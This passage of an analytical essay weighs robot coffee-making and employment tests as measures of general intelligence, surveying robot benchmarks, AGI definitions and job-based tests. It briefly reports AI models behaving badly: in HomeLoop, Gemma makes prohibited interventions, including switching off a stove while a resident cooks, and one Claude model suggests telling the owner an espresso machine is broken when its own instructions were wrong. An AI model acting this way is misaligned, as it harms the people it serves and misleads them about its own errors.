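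Customers of Physical Intelligence still adapt its models to their own work. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets developers upload data and fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular application. The coffee test would allow fine-tuning a robot to make coffee in general, but not fine-tuning it for each customer's kitchen, because those kitchens would no longer be unseen.

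### What happens when the kitchen changes

Simulations show in more detail how well robots do the steps involved in making coffee, because researchers can easily run the same task in many kitchens. The widely used RoboCasa365 has 365 household tasks in 2,500 virtual kitchens, and researchers usually report results on 50 of the tasks. According to the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), 18 of these test a single skill, such as opening a drawer, while 32 chain together two to fifteen subtasks. Half of the chained tasks are of types that never appear in the pretraining demonstrations.

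Scores are low. *CheckVLA* (2026) reports an average of 36.1% for a system that checks its own actions as it works, compared with about 17% for π0.5. In *PhyAgentOS* (2026), letting models try again after a failure raised π0.5 from 17.6% to 26.8%, and the best of the three models tested reached 42.8%. π0.5 looks much worse here than in the three real homes, perhaps partly because the simulation gives no credit for half-finished work and uses a robot with one arm instead of two.

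The individual tasks are more informative than the averages. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) lists results for one system that RoboCasa's maintainer ran again independently, with 30 attempts at each task:

| Simulated task | Successes out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Open a cabinet | 22 |
| Turn on the tap | 10 |
| Navigate in the kitchen | 8 |
| Turn on an electric kettle | 7 |
| Set up a mug for coffee | 5 |
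| Turn off the stove | 4 |

If success on each task were independent of the others, this system would open a cabinet, turn on the tap and switch on the kettle in sequence only about 6% of the time. Other systems have higher average success rates, so robots can do better than this. But these are among the easiest parts of making coffee, and a 10-year-old would expect to do all of them on the first try.

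The simulation can also be easier than a real kitchen. In the setup that the *Auriga Technical Report* follows, the system can read the code that decides whether the task is complete and see the current values that the code checks. A robot in a stranger's house has no equivalent way to confirm that it has switched on the kettle.

*HomeLoop* (2026) measured how changing the home affected the success of Gemma 4 31B, a language model, in directing a simulated robot and smart-home devices. The model was tested first in one main house and then in ten others. The test used only tasks that a scripted program had already completed in the new homes, so every task was possible. Gemma succeeded in 73 of 174 combinations of home and task, or 42.0%. Based on its results in the main house, it would have been expected to succeed in 105, or 60.3%.

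Some of the new failures were dangerous or annoying. Gemma made no prohibited interventions in the main run but made them in 15 episodes in the new homes. In seven of the eight homes where the researchers ran one particular task, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

### Is planning or movement the bigger problem?

The LessWrong experiment of December 2025 tested Claude Sonnet 4.5's planning by itself, using a person in place of a robot. The writer photographed a London flat that Claude had never seen, sent Claude the pictures and carried out its written instructions, but also gave it some extra help. The experiment covered finding the kitchen, finding the coffee and brewing it, but not getting through the front door or serving the coffee in another room.

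Claude sent the writer to the living room before finding the kitchen. In the kitchen, it mistook a saucepan for a kettle and a thermos mug for a French press. It also mistook cocoa for instant coffee, although it asked for another photo, and a jar of instant coffee was next to the cocoa. It never asked to see the whole room, so it never saw the real kettle. The writer thought Claude relied too much on things it had already seen instead of looking around for something better.

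From Claude's three unrecoverable mistakes, the ones that a human had to correct, a commenter estimated its time horizon for coffee. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses this measure for the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Three mistakes in a job that takes a person about seven minutes is one every 2.3 minutes. If mistakes happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of working for *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/2.3). This falls to 50% at:

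*t* = 2.3 × ln 2 ≈ 1.6 minutes

The commenter stressed how poor the data were. The 95% confidence interval, which Claude itself calculated, runs from 33 seconds to 8 minutes.

Readers who later tried the experiment at home got mixed results. One reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes in a smaller, tidier flat. Another said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in six minutes with one plausible failure, not saying to open the kettle before filling it, but the kitchen in that home was next to the entrance. A third saw two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, fail badly with an espresso machine. One of them suggested telling the owner that the machine was broken, when the problem was that the model had repeatedly pointed to the wrong button.

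It is hard to say how much of this variation came from the models and how much from the kitchens. There was also no human comparison. A commenter who gives remote support for industrial equipment thought a person would beat Claude by less than people expect, and described taking 20 minutes to discover that a customer's network cable was missing.

Butter-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in October 2025, compared language models with people on a series of tasks related to delivering butter. The models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner with no arms, so poor manipulation of objects could not explain their failures. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had most trouble with planning multi-step movements and with social understanding, both of which a robot would need in a stranger's home. However, the trials did not involve unseen homes, and newer models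 may have narrowed the gap.

More recent language models can plan for a robot with hands. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes HomeBody, a system from Stanford University and Caltech in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directs a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall. The robot first explored an unfamiliar laboratory kitchen and built a virtual copy of it to remember where things were. In one task, it gathered coffee bags and threw away spoiled milk and juice. In another, a person asked for medicine without saying where it was. The robot searched its stored images, found the right drawer, opened it and handed over the tablets.

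In HomeBody, Astra chooses among five ready-made skills, such as grasping or opening a drawer, and ordinary software, rather than a VLA, calculates the movements. If a grasp fails, the robot tries another or changes position, and Astra makes a new plan if that doesn't work. HomeBody is good evidence that a machine can search an unfamiliar kitchen, which is one of the harder parts of the coffee test. But the evidence comes from two tasks in a single laboratory kitchen, and most of the videos are sped up, at times by a factor of 14. The robot also stood still while Astra was processing, and its finger motors overheated during long use.

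*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) combines the two approaches, with a language model choosing the steps and a VLA carrying them out. Movement remains difficult even with a better planner. In tests by the nonprofit RoboCurve, which Berliner Zeitung also reports, Astra used two robot arms to put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, while Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 8. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts.

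In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra leans towards the robots' "brains", as she thinks was the case with self-driving cars. Lee points to their bodies. Human hands have a huge number of touch sensors, and picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. He adds that a robot is not much use if its elbow motor wears out after a week, however well it works until then.

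For brewing coffee, the evidence favours Cotra. Experts could correct the robot's espresso making by controlling Physical Intelligence's simple two-fingered grippers, so the hardware was good enough for much of the job under human control. Lee's point about durability matters more for a robot that has to work every day. HomeBody's fingers overheated, which supports his point, but the 13-hour espresso run suggests that at least some robot arms can keep going.

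### Home robots with remote operators

Companies have begun to offer household robots that cannot yet do the work alone. The robotics company 1X is taking orders for a humanoid called NEO and planned to begin US deliveries in 2026. Market Business News reports that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. The robot would need that help in a stranger's kitchen.

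Using human operators may be a sensible way to sell a robot, since an owner who wants clean dishes may not care who controls the arms. But a video of NEO making coffee in a customer's home would prove little unless the company disclosed whether anyone was operating it. The arrangement also raises privacy questions, because the operator can see the customer's kitchen.

*Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports that another company, based in San Francisco, is betting that humanoids can handle cluttered homes well enough to provide a cleaning service. Paying customers would be evidence of demand, but to learn anything about the robots' autonomy, we would also need to know how many visits they completed and how often people stepped in.

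### The evidence for each stage

The table compares the best evidence with the stages in the 2012 version of the coffee test and the shorter version's requirement to figure out the machine. A robot would have to complete all of them in one visit.

| Stage | Best evidence | Was the home unseen? | Human control or help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock, explain the errand and wait for an invitation | No measured result | – | – |
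| Find the kitchen | Claude directed a person there after a wrong turn | Yes | A person did all the moving |
| Find the coffee and equipment | HomeBody found tablets in a drawer, according to Berliner Zeitung | Yes, but only one laboratory kitchen | None reported |
| Figure out an unfamiliar machine | π0.7's success with an air fryer rose from 5% to 95%, according to BusinessGhana | The appliance was new to the robot | A researcher reworded the instructions |
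| Brew the coffee | Amin and colleagues report over 90% success with espresso | No | Teleoperated corrections during training |
| Make it to the householder's taste | No measured result | – | – |
| Serve it in another room | No measured result with a hot drink | – | – |
| Complete the whole visit | No credible claim | – | – |

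## Would making coffee in a stranger's house show general intelligence?

A robot that isn't generally intelligent could probably complete the whole visit, even in enough unseen homes to rule out luck. A generally intelligent machine could probably also fail to make the coffee. A tester could fix much of this by adding an unannounced second chore and a trial in which a person drives the robot.

### Hall's argument from cost

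J. Storrs Hall's case for the test is an argument about money. In his account for Foresight Institute, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Kitchens, coffee containers and machines vary so much that programming the robot's movements for each one would cost a prohibitive amount.
2. Engineers could still hand-code most of the skills, but it would be much cheaper to build a coffeemaker into the robot.
3. The only economical way to approach the task is therefore to build general learning skills.
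4. A robot with those skills could learn any similar domestic chore as well.

Adams and colleagues keep the conclusion and add that cheating would be extremely difficult, because no other route is reasonably economical.

This argument concerns what people would bother to build rather than what they could build. The test requires the robot to use the household's equipment, so a robot with its own coffeemaker would fail. The second step therefore shows only that nobody who simply wanted coffee would hand-code the skills. A company that wanted to announce the first AGI would have a different motive and perhaps a much larger budget, just as IBM presumably built Deep Blue for reasons other than saving on chess players' wages.

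The conclusion is also narrow, because a machine that can learn any similar domestic chore might still be very bad at contract law.

### Buying the skill with data

Hall compared hand-coding with building a general learner. Robotics companies have since taken an approach somewhere between the two, training models on an enormous number of recordings. A company could keep adding kitchens to the training data until its robot made coffee almost everywhere. The robot would pass the test in homes that supplied no data, but it might still be unable to learn bookkeeping or bicycle repair.

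*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a system's skill at a task depends heavily on how much knowledge its designers build in and how much training data they supply. With unlimited amounts of either, they can make the system as skilled at the task as they like, so its skill doesn't show how well it copes with things nobody prepared it for.

Chollet also explains why skill is better evidence of general intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. We can't infer the same of a machine that acquired the skill without such an ability.

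The same is true of coffee. Hall's 10-year-old can make it in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice, and we can be fairly sure that the child can also learn to feed a cat and subtract fractions. Learning so much in a week is impressive, but the coffee test doesn't limit the robot's practice, which may have taken thousands of hours.

Chollet concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks. This follows from his definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this efficiency, but accepts that the efficiency is one manifestation of it. If this efficiency is even a part of general intelligence, someone running the coffee test who looks only at the finished skill will miss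 that part.

Hall's prediction has held up well in one respect, since companies did turn to learning systems and the same kind of model can learn several chores. But most of the learning happens before the robot reaches the customer's house. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), notes that many current systems learn only during training or from material they are given while in use, whereas a robust system should keep acquiring new skills and retain them. Retraining a model to load dishwashers shows that the engineers' method can produce many skills, but not that the robot in the kitchen can learn one by itself.

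### The big switch statement

Adams and colleagues raise a related worry about any evaluation of AGI that consists of a long list of tasks. A team could write a narrow program for each task and join them with a "big switch statement", which is code that selects the program to run based on the input. The result would be useless for any task missing from the list. The coffee test is a single task, but it divides easily into knocking, navigating, searching, brewing and serving, and a team could write a narrow program for each.

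They don't rule out that human intelligence is itself something like a big switch statement, though they would rather not encourage researchers to build one. Their main reply is that many of the abilities they want to test involve learning and generalisation. For instance, a program that could learn a game by experimenting with the controls would be doing much more than following a script, even if a switch statement had selected that program. They also recommend moderately broad families of tasks, and environments that the builders can't know in advance.

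The reply works better for their full set of scenarios than for coffee alone, because making coffee in a stranger's house doesn't require the robot to learn anything. A robot might learn from observation that a percolator needs its lid, but its builders could just as well program that in.

Finding narrow programs inside a robot doesn't show that the robot lacks general intelligence either. HomeBody's ready-made skills are simple, for instance, and any generality the system has comes from the language model that chooses among them.

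In the extreme version of the worry, the machine has no intelligence at all. A commenter on Leiter Reports (2026) objects that a large enough look-up table, which stores a response for every possible input, could in principle do any task. If so, performance alone can't define intelligence. An argument like Hall's, based on the resources required, rules out such a table in practice. A single black-and-white camera with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey can produce 256^1,000,000 different images, a number with more than 2.4 million digits. Nobody could build a table that size, so a robot that passes the test must be doing something cleverer. But the same argument doesn't rule out a model trained on a hundred thousand kitchens, which would be expensive but possible.

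### An unannounced second chore

A tester could distinguish a coffee specialist from a general learner by asking for something else after the coffee. Adams and colleagues already have most of the ingredients. They require that new tasks should not involve reprogramming, and that any changes to the system should come from the system itself. One of their other scenarios tests a machine on video games that its developers didn't know about beforehand. They don't attach such a condition to the coffee test, but it could work like this:

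1. People unconnected with the developers write a large pool of chores and keep it secret.
2. The developers stop changing the robot's software and disclose which chores they trained it to do.
3. After the robot has served the coffee, the tester draws a chore at random, and the householder asks for it in her own words.
4. If the robot fails, the householder demonstrates the chore or talks it through, as she would for a 10-year-old, and the robot tries again.

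A robot's second attempt at a chore is more informative than its first, because a robot that succeeds immediately may have practised elsewhere. If a robot fails, watches a demonstration and then succeeds, observers have seen it learn something.

The pool of tasks should include unrelated work as well as housework, because Hall's argument covers only domestic chores similar to making coffee, such as descaling a kettle. Unrelated tasks could include sorting receipts by month and adding them up, or learning a card game well enough to play it with the householder.

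| What the robot does after making coffee | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fails similar chores even after a demonstration | It is a coffee specialist |
| Does familiar chores at once but can't learn new ones | Its developers trained it on a lot of housework |
| Learns similar chores but not unrelated work | It is the domestic learner Hall described |
| Learns both | It has a much better claim to general intelligence |

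One extra chore would not be enough. If the developers happened to have trained the robot for 80% of the pool, the chore would have an 80% chance of being familiar. With ten independent draws, the chance that all ten were familiar would fall to about 11% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), an earlier Google DeepMind framework, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues also want testers to keep adding new tasks. They accept that a system might always fail some test nobody has thought of, but expect that the remaining failures would eventually be too specialised to matter in practice.

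The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for AGI. One of them, working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, is similar to the coffee test. The others are understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a long program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues think that failing some of these tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing them would be sufficient. The coffee test covers only one task, so passing it would not be enough to show general intelligence.

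### Can something be intelligent and fail?

A person who is paralysed from the neck down can't make coffee by herself, but that doesn't count against her general intelligence. She may teach physics or run a company, and she could tell somebody else exactly how to make the coffee. A machine's failure at the coffee test likewise shouldn't automatically count against its intelligence.

A program that matched people at all mental work and learned new subjects as quickly as a good student would still fail the coffee test if it had no body. The failure would show only that it had no robot to control, even if we refused to call it an AGI for that reason.

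Some researchers already make this kind of claim for existing software. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current AI has human-level intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards once we compare them fairly with people. They start from a definition that covers almost all *cognitive* tasks a human can do. A language model's lack of arms therefore doesn't refute them, though they may be wrong about how well current systems do such tasks.

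### How recent definitions treat physical ability

Morris and colleagues propose six principles for defining AGI, one of which is to exclude physical tasks. In their view, the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. They note that most definitions focus on non-physical tasks and that machines' physical abilities seem to lag behind their other abilities.

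If the lag is meant as a reason to leave out physical tasks, it is a poor one, because machines were once terrible at conversation and nobody concluded that conversation had nothing to do with intelligence. The appeal to existing definitions is fairer, since a new definition should stay close to what people mean, but it doesn't explain why physical tasks should be left out.

They do require some abilities that a coffee test would exercise, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. A robot that searched the wrong cupboards for an hour without asking where the coffee was would fall short by their standard too, for cognitive rather than physical reasons.

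*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores ten areas of ability, each worth 10%, and leaves out motor skills and touch in order to test the mind rather than the motors and sensors attached to it. Marcus, who had wanted an AGI to be able to cook in any kitchen, is a co-author.

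The definition still includes physical understanding. The paper's sample questions include what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete and which path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase. A system could therefore show that it understands percolators without lifting one. The paper uses a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and cheaply than people. Some job-based definitions of AGI also leave out physical work.

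Hendrycks and colleagues exclude bodily abilities because they want to measure the mind, but this reason supports only part of the exclusion. It is a good reason to ignore how strong a robot's grip is, but not obviously a reason to ignore how skilfully the robot uses it. When a pianist improves her motor skills by practising for a year, most of what changes is in her brain. Hendrycks and colleagues also give some credit for moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, which comes close to a motor skill. They acknowledge that they deliberately leave out bodily abilities that the psychologist Howard Gardner counts as a form of intelligence.

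Burnell and colleagues give the body a somewhat larger role. Their ten faculties include "generation", the ability to produce outputs, which covers motor control as well as text and speech. But they treat generation as carrying out an action, which can be at least partly separated from deciding what to do. They also don't require every sense. They write that touch, smell and a sense of temperature would be useful for a machine that cooks, but that the importance of these senses for intelligent behaviour remains unclear.

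It is hard to tell how they would score a system that speaks and writes fluently but has no body. They hold that a system that lags behind people in any one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence, but they leave open how to combine the separate scores within a faculty, so excellent speech might or might not make up for a complete lack of movement.

### The case for counting perception and action

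Some researchers think a machine can't become generally intelligent without a body. Adams and colleagues report the argument that human intelligence develops within a complex body, so AGI may have to develop in the same way. Morris and colleagues allow that physical experience might be necessary to build the knowledge of the world that some mental tasks require.

Even if this is true, the coffee test isn't necessary, because a system without a body would also fall short on some mental tasks, which can be tested without a kitchen. The evidence so far is mixed. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 points out of 10 for visual processing, with none for visual reasoning. A system can evidently learn a lot of abstract work without a body. GPT-5's weakness in visual reasoning might come from a lack of physical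 experience or equally from poor training on images, and newer models may have overcome it.

Others count skilled perception and action as part of intelligence, however a system acquires them. The competencies that Adams and colleagues associate with human-level intelligence include vision, touch, physical skill, tool use and navigation. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) uses the psychologist Robert Sternberg's term "practical intelligence" for the ability to handle real situations, as opposed to solving problems by logical reasoning. Pouring from an unfamiliar pot seems to involve some of it, because you have to guess how full the pot is, watch the liquid approach the spout and slow down before the cup overflows.

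People who hold this view have a reasonable reply to the example of paralysis. The paralysed woman can see the kitchen, work out where the coffee probably is and notice that the percolator has no lid. Her case shows that intelligence doesn't require hands, but it may still require perception and practical judgement. The reply justifies keeping most of the coffee test, including the search, the planning and the conversation with the householder, but not failing a machine just because it has no limbs.

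### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play draughts or do an intelligence test as well as an adult, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He explained this, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains so good at both that people hardly notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so it feels like hard work. Making coffee feels easy because the difficult parts, perception and movement, happen unconsciously.

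If Moravec is right, our sense of a task's difficulty is a bad guide to what a machine's success at it means. People once read too much into success at chess because they found the game hard themselves. They could also read too much into success at household chores, because robots have failed at them for decades. A task can remain beyond machines for a long time because it needs very good vision and motor control, so the first robot to do household chores would not necessarily have a general mind.

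The paradox also makes it easy to confuse the body with the mind. The brain does much of the work Moravec described, so a clumsy robot doesn't necessarily have bad hardware, but it isn't necessarily stupid either. A robot that drops a cup may have weak fingers, no sense of touch, poor control of its movements or no idea that cups break, and a video of the accident might not show which.

### Letting a person drive the robot

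Teleoperation can't count as the robot's own performance, but it makes a useful control condition. A person operates the same robot in the same kitchen, seeing only through its cameras and working under the same time limit. If the person makes the coffee and the robot's own software can't, the robot's body is capable of the task and the software is the limitation.

| | Software succeeds | Software fails |
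|---|---|---|
| **Operator succeeds** | The robot can do the job alone | The body is good enough, so the software is at fault |
| **Operator fails** | The software uses this body better than the operator does | The body or the controls may be at fault, so the trial shows little about the software |

We should judge the software's success rate against the operator's. Suppose the software makes coffee in 12 homes out of 30, or 40%. If the operator succeeds in 24 homes, including all 12 of those, the software has succeeded in half of the homes where the robot's body was shown to be good enough. If the operator succeeds in only 13, the software is doing nearly as well as a person could with that machine, and the developers should probably spend their money on better robot hands.

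Sharrock and colleagues have already run a small version of this control. The three people who far outscored the language models in Butter-Bench steered the same armless robot through a web interface, with the same tools and no advance knowledge of the tasks or the building. In one task, the user had moved from the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice this and ask where he was. None of the six models succeeded in any of its five attempts, but the people always did, so the robot's wheels and camera were adequate for the task.

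The researchers had designed the controls for language models, and the people were slower on every task, so the comparison if anything favoured the models. But three people are a small sample, and because the robot had no arms, the result doesn't show whether current robot hands are good enough to make coffee.

An operator's failure is harder to interpret than a success, because delayed video, awkward controls or a lack of practice could have caused it. A careful tester would use several operators and let them practise in another home first.

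If an operator succeeds, however, the tester still doesn't know which part of the software is at fault. The tester can find out by dividing the work between a person and the software. In one trial, a person chooses each step and the robot's software carries out the movements, so a failure suggests a problem with motor control. In another, the AI chooses the steps and a person carries them out, as in the London experiment with Claude, so a failure suggests a problem with perception or judgement.

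The same arrangement would make the coffee test fairer to anyone without working hands. A paralysed person could take it by steering the robot with her voice or eyes. A program without a body could take it by controlling the same robot, with as much practice as a human operator who had already used it to make coffee. If the program still couldn't make coffee, it would have failed to learn to use an unfamiliar tool that a person had learned to use in the same time, so its lack of arms wouldn't explain the failure.

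## What would a machine have to do to pass the employment test?

To pass Nils Nilsson's employment test, a machine would have to be able to do most paid human jobs acceptably. It wouldn't have to be employed in any of them. The test covers far more than the coffee test does, but it is harder to judge whether a machine has passed, because "most jobs" can mean several things and the list of jobs keeps changing. Others have since proposed similar tests, and the same machine could pass some of them and fail others.

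### Nilsson's 22 jobs

Nilsson proposed the test as a replacement for the Turing test in a 2005 *AI Magazine* article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". As Foresight Institute quotes him, AI programs would have to be able to perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably.

Nilsson illustrated this with 22 job titles from America's Job Bank, an official job listing. Nilsson (2008) reused the sample in a lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, and put the full list at more than 1,500 jobs. Some of the 22 are mostly physical, such as roofer's helper, dishwasher, farm worker and hand packer. Others mostly involve documents or computers, such as paralegal, proofreader, financial examiner and computer programmer. Marriage and family counsellors, receptionists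 and tour guides deal with people all day, and home health aides need physical strength as well as tact. The sample also includes housekeeping cleaners, whose work, J. Storrs Hall noted, includes everything in the coffee test.

A program without a body could therefore score well on part of the list but could never finish it. Nilsson intended the test to include physical work. His essay *The Future of Work* describes the goal of his field as automating all the tasks that people can do, "cognitive as well as physical".

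Unlike a pass-or-fail test, measuring a fraction can show progress long before any machine reaches a full score. But it needs a standard for "acceptably", and the obvious one is whatever an employer would accept from a person in the same job. *Beyond the Turing Test* points out that this standard is higher than the average person's ability, since people tend to take jobs they are good at and then improve with practice. An AI proofreader would have to match working proofreaders, most of whom spell better than the average person.

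### One system that can learn, or thousands that can't

Nilsson opposed building a separate program for each job, though a company could raise his fraction that way. In the abstract that Adams and colleagues quote, he argues for general-purpose, "educable" systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. He suggests starting with a machine that has minimal, though still extensive, built-in abilities, which must include the ability to improve by learning.

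His measure doesn't reflect this preference, because the fraction is the same whether one machine can do 800 jobs or 800 machines can do one job each. Only the first would be much evidence of general intelligence. Later economic definitions often don't distinguish the two cases either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of AGI definitions, describes the whole group as covering "a system, or collection of systems".

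To test for AGI, the employment test should therefore require the same system to do every job, and should record how much help it needed to learn each one. The amount of help also matters to employers. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) argues that a method for building human-level systems in any field might not matter much economically if experts had to spend a lot of time adapting the system to each new field. A law firm where experienced paralegals train new ones can't hire a team of machine learning engineers every time the filing rules change.

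### How to examine a machine for a job

In his article for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser suggests drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and giving machines a vocational exam for each. His example is the American commercial driver's licence, which requires a written exam and a driving exam. This would be fairly cheap because many of the exams already exist, but Davis's warning that human tests presuppose basic human abilities applies here.

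*Beyond the Turing Test* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks on the same problem and adds that job interviews don't help, because they consist of short questions that need little background knowledge, the kind language models answer best. The article recommends a trial project that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer and that depends on knowledge an employee picks up over time. Its author couldn't see how to design a self-contained project for jobs that involve a lot of contact with colleagues or customers, and about half the jobs in Nilsson's sample do.

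The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes two exploratory studies in which experts rated how well AI and robots could do 13 tasks from six occupations. Many of the tasks are physical and take place in messy real-world settings. Computer scientists are often unfamiliar with them, so the project had to develop new ways of collecting the ratings. These ratings are only expert opinions, and no employer would hire a machine on the basis of them.

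An employee also has to work out what needs doing. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* calls this problem "messiness", meaning that the instructions are ambiguous and the outcome matters more than the steps. A test that includes a clear description of each task leaves out this part of the job.

### Radiology: what machines can do and what hospitals do

Nilsson eventually decided that a machine needs only the potential to automate a job to pass the test. Expert surveys have adopted a similar rule. For example, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) tells respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

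In *The Future of Work*, Nilsson listed radiologists among the professionals whom automation would soon affect, and predicted that businesses would not hesitate to replace people with cheaper machines. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

Software did become good at reading scans. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial of about 80,000 women, reported by Kristina Lång and colleagues in 2023, software sorted half of the women's scans by risk so that most of those scans needed only one radiologist. This took 44% fewer readings than the usual method, and the radiologists found at least as many cancers.

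Yet radiologists did not lose their jobs. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American diagnostic radiology training programmes were offering a record number of places and that radiologists' average pay had risen 48% since 2015. By 2025, US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology.

Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, use them as their example of how every job is a bundle of tasks. Radiologists also supervise scans, carry out procedures and discuss results with patients and other doctors. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

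If software took over all of that 36%, the same number of patients would need only 64% as many hours of radiologists' time. But if faster, cheaper scans led doctors to order more, the remaining work would grow too. Hospitals would need all their radiologists again once the number of scans had risen by 56%, since 1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56.

Hospitals also have reasons not to use software that works. *Modeling Progress in AI* notes that a system may beat people in almost every case but fail catastrophically in a way no human would, which deters companies that fear lawsuits. *Beyond the Turing Test* adds that employers may be slow to trust a machine that has an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses, and that the law may require a licensed person to do the work.

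Counting the radiologists who still have jobs would therefore suggest that AI can do none of their work, and counting the hospitals that have bought software would suggest that it can do nearly all of it. Nilsson's rule avoids both mistakes, but it relies on a machine's *potential* to replace radiologists, which is easy to claim and harder to check than whether a hospital still employs them. *Beyond the Turing Test* instead defines human-level performance as the level at which employers stop using people, because this is visible, and accepts that the evidence will arrive late.

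A full trial would be better than either. A hospital could let the machine do everything a radiologist does for several months, while a doctor checks the results, and score the work whether or not it kept the machine afterwards.

### Why people might keep jobs that machines do better

*What Will Remain for People to Do* argues that people might keep some jobs even if machines could do every useful task more productively. The reason is comparative advantage, the principle by which countries gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything.

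Suppose that in an hour a robot can wash 20 loads of dishes or check 10 contracts, while a person can wash 10 loads or check one contract. The robot is better at both. But in the time it takes to wash 10 loads, the robot could have checked five contracts, and the person only one. As long as there aren't enough robots to do everything, a sensible owner would have robots check contracts and people wash dishes. An observer who looked only at who washed the dishes would wrongly conclude that robots couldn't wash them.

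Some jobs also depend on being done by a person. The survey wording excludes tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Marriage counselling might be another. If half of all couples refused to talk to a machine, but the rest did as well with it as with a human counsellor, it would be odd to say the machine couldn't do the job.

### What the later tests count as passing

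In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, Brooks replaces the long list with two jobs that he thinks are about as subtle as most human occupations. The first is caring for the elderly. A robot lives for 10 or 20 years with an ageing man named Rodney, and it has to recognise his relatives and decide whom to let in at the door. It has to know that a used tissue on the floor needs different treatment from a sock. As Rodney starts to lose words, it has to work out what he means by "the red thing over there", and eventually it has to lift him safely out of bed. If it notices one morning that his pyjamas are wet and he asks it not to tell his children, it must decide whether to keep his secret.

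The second job, services logistics planner, doesn't require a body. The machine must design a hospital's dialysis ward as if nobody had ever built one, so it has no examples to copy. It must anticipate problems the hospital never mentioned, such as boredom in the waiting room and patients who arrive late because of the weather. It must also defend its design to insurers and resist cuts to the important parts.

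Brooks admits that some readers will want a simple score. He compares the jobs to a PhD, which has no multiple-choice test, and thinks we could judge the machines only by challenging them for many years. That is probably true of the care worker, but it also means that nobody could announce a pass until long after the machine had become useful. A reader of his post objected to the planner because people usually design things poorly the first time, so a machine that got the first dialysis ward right would be superhuman.

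Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test, the January 2026 proposal behind the call-centre trial, takes days instead of years. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* lets the judge choose any remote work and keep it secret until the test begins, because developers tend to tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test they can see in advance. But Ng doesn't specify how many different jobs the judges should try, and a week of good work in a call centre would show rather little about whether a machine could do accounting.

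Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the drop-in remote worker in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagined an AI agent that joins a company like any new employee, messages its colleagues, uses the company's software and works alone for weeks to finish a project. He expected companies to adopt such an agent much more readily than earlier AI tools, because they wouldn't have to reorganise their work around it. If he is right, the delay would be shorter for office work than it was for radiology. His description doesn't set a pass mark, however, and a company can call almost any office software a "worker".

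*Economic Turing Test* summarizes a proposal by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An employer takes on an agent for one to three months and learns only afterwards that it was a machine. If it did the job well enough, it passes for that job. Mann would choose a representative basket of jobs, much as economists choose a basket of goods to compare prices, and weight each job by the money paid for it. Once AI passes for half of the basket, he would say that "transformative AI" has arrived, a term he prefers to AGI. His test brings back some of the disguise that made the Turing test unattractive. An employer could instead know that the worker is a machine and judge only the work, which would also let the test include jobs where everyone can see the robot.

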